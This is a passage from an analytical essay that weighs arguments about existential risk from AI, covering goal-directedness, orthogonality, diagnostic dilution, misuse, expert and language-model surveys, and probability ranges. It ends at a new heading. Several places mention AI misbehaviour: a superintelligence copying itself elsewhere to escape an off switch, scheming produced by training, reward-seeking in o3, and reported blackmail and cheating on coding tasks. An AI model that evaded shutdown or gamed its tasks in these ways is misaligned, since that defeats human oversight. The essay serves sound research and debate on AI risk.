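Writers on AI risk often say that an AI will be "goal-directed", but Grace thinks they use the word in several senses. The sense that makes most goals deadly is utility maximisation, in which an agent always does whatever scores highest on a fixed scale. She imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both. But if each wants to maximise and energy is limited, they compete for all of it.

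A system can also push towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and describes a rough scale that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also opens the windows, to a system that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. A household robot made up of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" could tidy the house every day without ever looking for a new way to get it tidy.

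She argues that companies have reasons to build systems that fall well short of full maximisers. If a maximiser with slightly wrong goals would wreck the world, weaker versions should cause smaller problems that customers would notice and dislike. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Some theorists expect an AI to become a maximiser by itself, because inconsistent preferences would leave it worse off and it would want to correct them. Grace's counterexample is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most corrections would do better than this one, but the example shows that an agent that wants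 to be consistent won't necessarily become more so.

The goals must also extend far into the future. Grace points out that someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the game gathering resources to get better at chess.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that an AI needn't be a perfect maximiser to respond to incentives. Even if its behaviour comes from a collection of habits, they argue, training has selected those habits partly for their usefulness. They expect any AGI to be capable of planning because planning is so useful. They add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it safely, even though people are far from consistent maximisers. But they accept that systems with limited goals, or without a general ability to plan, may be less prone to extreme power-seeking.

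The weaker form of the premise has become much less doubtful since 2022. Grace thought that if this gap mattered, most demand might be for systems that turn an input into an output, such as the image generator DALL-E, and that only a small part of the economy would use AIs as agentic as humans. Companies now sell agents that often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. But an agent could do this without having any preferences about the next century, so the success of these agents is weak evidence for the stronger form, which the argument for catastrophe uses.

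### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing twice?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, allege that the standard argument contains an equivocation, which means that a word changes its meaning between one premise and the next. They state the argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

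Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

In the first premise, "superintelligent" means better than humans in virtually every domain. In the second, "intelligence" means skill at finding the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept both premises if the word keeps its separate meaning in each, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. If "intelligence" has the broad meaning in both, they doubt the second premise, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be able to too.

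Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imagined, vastly improved Go program. Pessimists expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both premises require only one kind of intelligence, skill at finding means. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips that would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. It can consider the idea that other things matter more,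 just as a person can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence doesn't make it more likely to accept a claim that is false by its own standard.

Dung defends the same position in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* with an example from football. A player who wants his team to win has a reason not to change that goal, because if he did, he might join the other side. Similarly, an AI could know perfectly well what morality requires and still have no reason, given its present goal, to adopt morality as its goal.

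Häggström describes one kind of exception. An AI whose goal is to produce paperclips might meet a stronger AI that promises it 10^17 paperclips if it adopts an ecologist's goals, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The first AI would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, but he doesn't think they undermine the argument.

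Häggström and Dung show that the argument can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, but their defence assumes an AI that judges everything, including its own goals, by a single fixed standard. People usually reconsider a goal in light of other things they care about. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of drives, and an AI like that might well revise some of them on reflection, for better or worse. The answer to the charge of equivocation therefore relies on the strong form of goal-directedness that Grace disputes.

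### What happens when a description gets broader

MIRI's essay *The Problem* has been accused of a different logical error, diagnostic dilution, which means replacing something one knows with a broader, less informative description and then drawing a conclusion from that description. For example, suppose you want to guess how many children a stranger has. The number will fit into a common computer format that holds whole numbers from 0 to about 2.1 billion, and about 99.95% of those numbers are over a million. Concluding that the stranger probably has more than a million children would ignore the fact that the number is a count of someone's children.

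The argument about AI, in a simplified form, begins with a system that can do something long and complicated, such as building a football stadium. Anything that can do this must be goal-directed in some sense. Most goal-directed agents would get rid of people who might interfere with them, so the stadium builder probably would too. With some invented numbers:

| Systems | Number | Would seize power | Share |
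|---|---|---|---|
| All goal-directed systems | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Those that build stadiums as their owners want | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Both percentages are correct, but someone who knows that a system belongs to the smaller group should use the 20%, because the 90% doesn't reflect that knowledge. If X is the specific description, Y the broader one and A a seizure of power, P(A | Y) can be high while P(A | X) is low, even though every X is a Y.

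There is a limit to how far the broad figure can mislead. If 10% of all the systems are safe and 80% of the stadium builders are, then the stadium builders can't be more than one-eighth of the total, because otherwise their safe members alone would exceed the 10%:

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

Defenders of the argument reply that systems which carry out long projects are the standard example of goal-directed agents, not a small, unusual group of them. Whether this is right depends on how much weight each kind of agent gets, and the argument doesn't specify a measure that would assign those weights.

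A better reply is that we don't know whether the AI belongs to the safe-looking group. We know only that it built stadiums properly in training, and it might want to build them whether or not that is legal. It might also have a goal without an end point, such as getting as much income as possible from a stadium, which gives it more use for the rest of the world's economy. Some pessimists may also believe that as AIs get smarter, they take on the traits of goal-directed agents in general, even traits their tasks don't require. That would fill the gap in the argument, but it is a substantial claim about training, and anyone who relies on it should state and defend it.

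Grace tests for missing premises by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. The same steps then imply that corporations will probably destroy the future. Yet most people think corporations cause serious problems but aren't an existential threat. One can answer that corporations consist of humans, aren't smart enough or don't act consistently enough. Grace argues that these differences then have to be premises in the argument about AI.

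### How bad is a small mistake?

Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile by imagining them with a whole part missing, such as the dislike of repetition. Grace objects that this is weak evidence about smaller errors. She compares values to human faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learned from photographs produce convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. AI systems now learn from examples, so she expects them to make different errors.

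People's values also differ from one another. If an AI's values fall within the human range, a future it controls may be no worse than one controlled by other people. Even some values outside that range might be safe enough if the AI has good reasons to behave well, as the worst humans often do.

One reply is that a maximiser searches for the places where its values are wrong. Suppose an AI compares a million plans. It correctly scores all but one of them at 100 or less, but it gives the last one 1,000 when its real value is −1,000. Its average error is only 0.002 points per plan, but it will always choose the disastrous plan. If it instead picked at random from the plans it rates in the top 1%, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that plan. A program that draws typical faces is more like the AI that picks at random. A program that searched for the image with the highest possible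 "face" score might find something nobody would recognise as a face.

So Grace's comparison works less well for a system that optimises very hard, which is where small errors are most dangerous. She also grants that training might produce a schemer. Its real goals could be almost anything, so the error wouldn't be small.

How bad the result is also depends on what counts as good. Yudkowsky ran a prediction market on what the reason would be if AGI had an okay outcome. He defined "okay" as at least 20% of the maximum attainable value, a threshold he admitted was arbitrary and personal. Some readers thought it was strangely high. If humans got 200 of a billion reachable galaxies, or 0.00002%, most people would consider that a wonderful result, but it would be a failure by the market's definition.

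The case for such a high threshold is that value may grow in proportion to resources. If so, a million galaxies full of happy people would be worth a million times as much as one, and losing nearly all of them would be an enormous loss even if nobody missed them. That is a serious position in ethics, but many people who hear that a good outcome is improbable will take it to mean that they are going to die. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to extinction, 50% to humans living well in one galaxy while AI takes the rest, and 40% to something better than Yudkowsky's threshold. Their chance of a good outcome is 90% if comfortable survival is enough and 40% if it isn't.

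### Aligned with whom?

The premises discussed so far mostly make a good outcome look less likely, but a common omission, misuse of AI, makes it look more likely. Soares left misuse out of his model, so his figure of more than 90% covers only misaligned AI. He explained that if humanity met all his requirements, he would be fairly optimistic that the people in charge would be reasonable. Anyone who infers a good outcome from successful alignment makes a similar assumption.

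Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung dispute the premise that alignment is enough for a good outcome. An AGI that does what its operators want will also do so when they are malicious or careless. If it is powerful enough to disempower humanity for its own purposes, it could also do so for theirs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that some alignment methods may make misuse easier. For instance, the developers of constitutional AI, in which a language model provides the feedback for training, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

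Suppose alignment has a 90% chance of succeeding. If it fails, there is an 80% chance of an AI takeover, and if it succeeds, there is a 10% chance that people use AGI to cause a catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Someone who left out misuse would estimate the risk at 8%. If alignment were certain to succeed, the risk would fall only to 10%.

One could avoid the problem by aligning AGI with everyone's interests instead of those of a few operators. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this is possible in principle, but developers would have to choose to do it, and others would have to be unable to undo it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expects a good chance of immense benefits if humanity solves the problems of both controlling AI and coordinating the people who build and use it.

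### Premises that speakers leave out

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly or offer a testable theory. The book's website lists cases of AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human vices. They also reject the argument that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals because many different goals could produce it. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, an idea nobody takes seriously without specific evidence.

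The comparison with a colleague is somewhat weak, because we already know a lot about what people are like, and nobody trained the colleague repeatedly until he seemed generous. But the complaint about testing is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a weak AI to behave well whether or not it would later turn on us, so its good behaviour isn't evidence against their view. Their final conclusion is therefore very hard to test in advance, though some of the premises are not. The claim that unintended goals can survive training implied a prediction about existing systems, and the later experiments on reward-seeking in o3 supported it.

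Unstated premises are common on every side. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 5% of their forecasts and 9% of their factual claims implicit, compared with about a third of their causal claims, 40% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements.

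The implicit premises in this study are assumptions inferred by the models to be ones a speaker needed, so another reader might fill the same gaps differently. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. People also leave more unsaid in conversation than in a paper. Even so, the result fits what happens with the word "good", since speakers mostly leave out what they assume everyone shares.

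On existential risk, though, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues compare two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. His unstated premise is that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely. LeCun argues that the risks are manageable, partly because people have always found countermeasures to new technology. This assumes that people will survive the first failure long enough to find one, which Yampolskiy denies. LeCun's argument may also be a case of diagnostic dilution, because the broad description "new technology" leaves out what might be different about AI.

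*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the premises of three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI causes today. This assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other, and Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it has. Another is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so we should work on those failings and needn't study AI takeover. But people may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter most.

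The third unstated premise is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, advised simply not building a doomsday computer. Swoboda and colleagues say this assumes that people will recognise a dangerous system before they build it, and that they will cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. They doubt both assumptions. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

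Other checkpoints come after someone has built a superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would foresee this and copy itself elsewhere, and that it could get whatever it needed by hacking, persuasion or trade. Their reply relies on defining superintelligence as far better than humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. That definition doesn't settle whether the off switch would work on a system that is only somewhat better than people, or much better at some things but not others.

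## What probability is reasonable when nobody knows?

Someone who doubts both the counting argument and the long lists of requirements still has to decide how worried to be. Most people in the debate agree that nobody knows how AGI will turn out. Some think this uncertainty makes high estimates of doom overconfident, others don't find it reassuring, and a few think nobody should give a single probability.

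### Does ignorance favour safety?

The economist Tyler Cowen finds reason for hope in this uncertainty. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, including an existential catastrophe. He suspects that people argue themselves into fear because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how the parts of a complicated future would fit together. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

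The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is his name for arguing that nobody can predict what will happen, so things will be fine. Suppose astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium. Somebody could list a hundred possibilities, including that the aliens kill everyone, and give each a 1% chance. Listing another hundred would halve the estimated chance that they kill everyone. This argument for optimism relies on the principle of indifference, and it fails for the same reason as the pessimists' argument from counting goals.

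Cowen's position might be stronger with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* puts the base rate for human extinction at zero and says that estimates ought to start there. Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could ever raise the estimate, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero. Alexander considers a milder version, which is that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everybody. He counters that about a dozen of our ancestral species each gave rise to a more intelligent successor that wiped it out. That history is doubtful, since a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor, but the example shows how much the base rate depends on which cases are chosen for comparison.

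Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every underlying frequency is equally likely at the outset, something that has happened *k* times in *n* cases has a (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of happening in the next. If a hundred inventions have all been harmless, the probability that the next one is harmful is 1/102, or about 1%. If a dozen successors have all been deadly, the probability that the next one is deadly is 13/14, or about 93%. AGI would be an invention and might also be a successor, and the rule doesn't determine which comparison to use.

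Alexander's own estimate is 33%. He says that any figure needs a specific case behind it, unless we are totally ignorant, in which case we should say 50%. The 50% rule fails here as it did for Keynes's unseen book cover, because extinction, survival without control and survival with control can't each have a probability of 50%. But Alexander is right that when Cowen calls catastrophe a "distant possibility", he is also making an estimate, which needs as much support as any other.

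### What if the model is wrong?

A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* observed that real uncertainty about AI should make optimists gloomier and pessimists more hopeful. Suppose a pessimist's picture of AI implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and an optimist's implies 0.1%. Each is 80% confident in their picture and would put the chance at 30% if it turned out to be wrong. Then

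pessimist: 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.85

optimist: 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06

Doubt therefore lowers confident predictions of doom, but it raises the optimist's estimate by much more in relative terms, multiplying it by about sixty. It can't make a pessimist into an optimist. Even if the pessimist were certain of safety whenever the picture was wrong, the estimate of doom would still be 79%.

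Lauro Langosco, who led the work on the CoinRun agent, has questioned whether being wrong would be good news. Flying is safe by default, because engineers have had decades to remove the dangers, and a crash usually takes several failures at once. A new computer program fails by default, and after the programmer fixes one bug, another is often enough to crash it. If a security engineer thinks a company's system is insecure but admits to not fully understanding it, that shouldn't reassure anybody. Langosco thinks that people with high and low estimates mostly disagree about which of these situations AGI resembles, and that an appeal to uncertainty doesn't settle that disagreement.

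Langosco describes someone whose views imply a 99% chance of a bad outcome, and who expects most surprises to make things worse. But regulation might give people ten more years, or research on reading a network's internals might go unusually well, and many unlikely possibilities like these could together lower the figure to 90%. Langosco considers this reasoning reasonable, though he doesn't go above 90% himself.

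Whether we expect AGI to fail by default also depends on what we compare it to. A commenter replied to Langosco that nearly all technologies made for profit are at least somewhat fine, and that companies have a strong incentive to make AI useful. First attempts at software usually fail, but rarely irreparably. Langosco's argument therefore depends on the premise that people get only one try, which is disputed.

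Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that uncertainty about the inputs lowers the estimate much further. Multiplying conditional probabilities that could each be wrong by orders of magnitude can produce a few very high results that dominate the average. Bates considers averages misleading here, gives a best estimate of about 1.6%, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Even if that conclusion is true, the risk could be much higher than 3% for anyone deciding what to do. Suppose nine of ten identical-looking machines each have a 1% chance of exploding and the tenth has a 90% chance. Someone who has to switch one on without knowing which it is faces a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 9.9%. This average is the right number for that decision, even though no single machine has a 9.9% risk.

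### Giving a range

If ignorance doesn't determine a single probability, as it didn't for Bertrand's chord, a person could use a range that includes every probability compatible with what they know. Someone whose range for catastrophe runs from 2% to 40% thinks catastrophe is less likely than getting heads on a fair coin and more likely than drawing a particular card from a shuffled pack (1.9%). They have no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six.

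The usual objection is that people's bets reveal a precise probability even if they deny having one. One defender of counting arguments imagines a bet about a separate world whose fate affects you only through the bet. You receive a billion dollars if superintelligence spares everyone there and pay one cent if it doesn't. Refusing would be absurd, and anyone who accepts seems to be acting on a probability.

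Accepting reveals very little, though. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the bet is favourable whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000,000 > *p* × 0.01

which holds for every *p* below about 99.999999999%. Someone with a range can accept any bet that is good at every point in it and decline the others. Take a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. A person with the range from 2% to 40% would buy it for less than 2 cents, sell it for more than 40, and do neither at prices in between. Their bets reveal two numbers instead of one.

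The objector can insist that people with no firm view take a side at every price, and they will then switch sides at some price. But having to choose doesn't make their opinion precise. If 10 cents matched someone's actual belief, the choice should be easy at 9 cents, whereas people with no firm view may find it just as hard as at 10.

Using a range of probabilities can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one ticket costs 10 cents and pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, and another costs 80 cents and pays $1 if there isn't. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe between 2% and 40% declines both, because the first could be worth only 2 cents and the second only 60. But buying both would cost 90 cents and pay $1 whatever happens. Anyone who uses a range must therefore consider related decisions together. They must also defend two endpoints, which may be no easier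 than defending one estimate.

A range of probabilities can still guide a decision. Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that would halve the probability of catastrophe, but whose drawbacks are as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. The measure is worth having if halving the probability lowers it by more than 5 percentage points, which happens when it starts above 10%.

| Cost of the measure | Worth it if the risk is above | Result for a range of 2% to 40% |
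|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1% | Adopt it |
| 5 points | 10% | Undecided |
| 30 points | 60% | Reject it |

People at opposite ends of the range agree about the versions of the measure with the smallest and largest drawbacks, so they don't need to settle the number for those. For the version with a 5-point drawback, they need better evidence or a rule about caution, such as choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. Adopting the measure when the risk is 2% loses 4 points, while rejecting it when the risk is 40% loses 15, so the rule favours adoption. If the range ended at 12%, rejecting it would lose at most 1 point, and the rule would favour rejection. Under this rule, someone who raises the top of their range out of modesty therefore becomes more willing to restrict AI.

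### Who has to prove what?

The dispute over the burden of proof is mostly about such undecided cases. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, argues that people who fear the destruction of humanity need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state. Bengio puts the burden on those who see nothing to worry about, and wants very strong evidence from them because the case for danger is plausible and the stakes are so high.

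Both are rules for acting without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and the choice between them should depend on which mistake would be worse and harder to correct. This favours Bengio if a pause is possible and reversible, since extinction can't be reversed. Cowen denies that the choice is so simple. He considers whether one would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and replies that nobody can stay on the ground, because the stability of recent decades is ending anyway. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation. If he is right, it may be impossible to take the measure that halves the risk, but political obstacles give no reason to think the risk is small.

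### Do experts fill the gap?

People who study AI may have better judgement about it than their arguments show. The project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to more than three times the median, so the "average expert" estimate depends heavily on which average is used.

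The survey asked other researchers a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though a narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians don't form a consistent estimate. Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that experts' forecasts are often inconsistent across wordings and that people should treat them as rough.

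Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took the survey, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined after reading the questions, objecting that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Grace answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners inflated the figure, but it also means that many respondents were guessing about something they had hardly considered.

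Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the estimates people give. In one experiment, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Grace notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and doubts that anyone who meant 0.0001% would write 5%. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly different version of the question put to the 1,321 researchers.

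The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 paid experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) to persuade one another over several months, but few changed their minds. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% and 1%.

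Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and current events, which may not make them better guides on AI. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that then happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. If so, both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more than experts. The superforecasters could still be right about the danger, but this record gives little reason to prefer their lower estimate of it.

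The tournament's organisers questioned another panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They asked for separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

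| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become. Agents that finish day-long software projects already barely fit the description of the slow world. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

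Figures from different surveys are easy to confuse because they refer to very different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. Those figures sound far more alarming than the tournament's, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

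Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a difference in odds of about ten million times, though some of these people mean different outcomes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates from researchers who work or have worked at the leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of these three numbers would not be meaningful, because they cover different periods and assume different conditions.

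### The opinion of 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question the 1,321 researchers had answered. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7% for one of the cheapest models and 13.2% for one of the most expensive.

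Kauk doubts that the 241 models are independent judges, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. They learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and their developers shaped their answers further. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models agree with one another even more, perhaps because they share more training data.

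Shared sources reduce the value of a large sample very quickly. If *n* judges are equally reliable and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the answers of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two independent estimates. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation. The same formula applies to AI researchers who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues. Kauk's study is weak evidence of how likely the end of the world is, although it is good evidence of what people will hear if they ask a chatbot about it.

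### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a tested theory, or with personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids with a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no tested theory, which leaves personal judgement, or what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

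A good record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor show this by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. With the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million predictions to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. A forecaster could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks ten thousandfold without anyone noticing. The same score has an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

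The calculation is a strong objection to treating 1% as a measured quantity. It is a weaker objection to higher estimates, because a few dozen questions would be enough to expose a forecaster who habitually said 40% when the truth was 1%, at least on matters people can check. It also gives no reason to think that the risk from AI is tiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor object, partly on political grounds, to basing policy on such forecasts, though not to using them in research or private decisions. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants restrictions. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think that doing so would probably increase existential risk.

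In a comment on the essay, Englander replied that if nobody can forecast existential risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander accepts that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high. The table for the range from 2% to 40% shows that the cheapest version of the measure is worth its cost at every point in that range. It is not worth its cost at a risk of 0.1%, so a government that decides by the lowest estimate, adopting only what would help at a negligible risk, would reject it.

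Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends probabilities as a way to communicate. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, while numbers let them compare how news would change their estimates. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first person might raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%.

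The first of those changes is too large. Evidence with a probability of 1% can multiply the probability of anything by at most 100, so one in a million could rise only to one in ten thousand:

P(catastrophe | attack) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(attack) = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

The slip supports Hickman's case in a way, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had called the risk "remote" and "serious".

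Grace adds that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on guesses about its harms and benefits. She would rather rely on the guesses of many informed people than on the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. Bengio considers the median of 5% an important signal but not enough on its own to drive policy. That seems about right. The surveys show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, but a government can't use them to determine whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

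### Which arguments get made

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has another reason to distrust high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and when he wrote, no community had put similar effort into looking for arguments against it. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer may therefore find the case for danger much better prepared, just as Christian apologists have polished answers to objections that most atheists have never bothered to develop.

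Suppose there are twenty good arguments to find on each side, and the worried community has found fifteen while its critics have found three. If a newcomer would have met roughly the same fifteen and three whether or not catastrophe was likely, the difference in numbers is hardly evidence. The content of each argument still counts. Sempere admits that the imbalance doesn't prove the worried community wrong, since defenders of evolution have also prepared much better answers than most creationists.

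He also doubts that concepts that predate modern machine learning, such as an agent that maximises a fixed scale, are reliable enough to support long chains of reasoning about today's systems. His estimate of doom was about 10%, which is still a substantial risk.

Selection can favour optimism too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are hopeful about the field's potential. AI companies can also fund arguments for continuing their work, and the case against high estimates has attracted more serious authors since Sempere wrote. Experiments are less prone to selection than arguments because researchers can't choose the results in advance. This holds only if they also publish disappointing results, as the student project on Olmo did.

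## How can a claim about existential risk be stated so that others can check it?

Someone who says "my P(doom) is 10%" has given others almost nothing to check. They may mean extinction or a loss of control, within ten years or ever, whether or not anybody builds AGI. A checkable claim takes more work:

1. Name the outcome and its threshold.
2. Fix the date, and say what the claim takes as given.
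3. Describe the process that will produce the AI, instead of counting possible AIs.
4. List premises from which the conclusion follows.
5. Give each premise a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true.
6. Add the other routes to the same outcome.
7. Say what observation would change each number.

These steps don't guarantee a good estimate, but with them critics can identify the line they reject. Bensinger structured his argument to allow this, though he used phrases such as "strong default" instead of numbers.

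### Outcome, date and conditions

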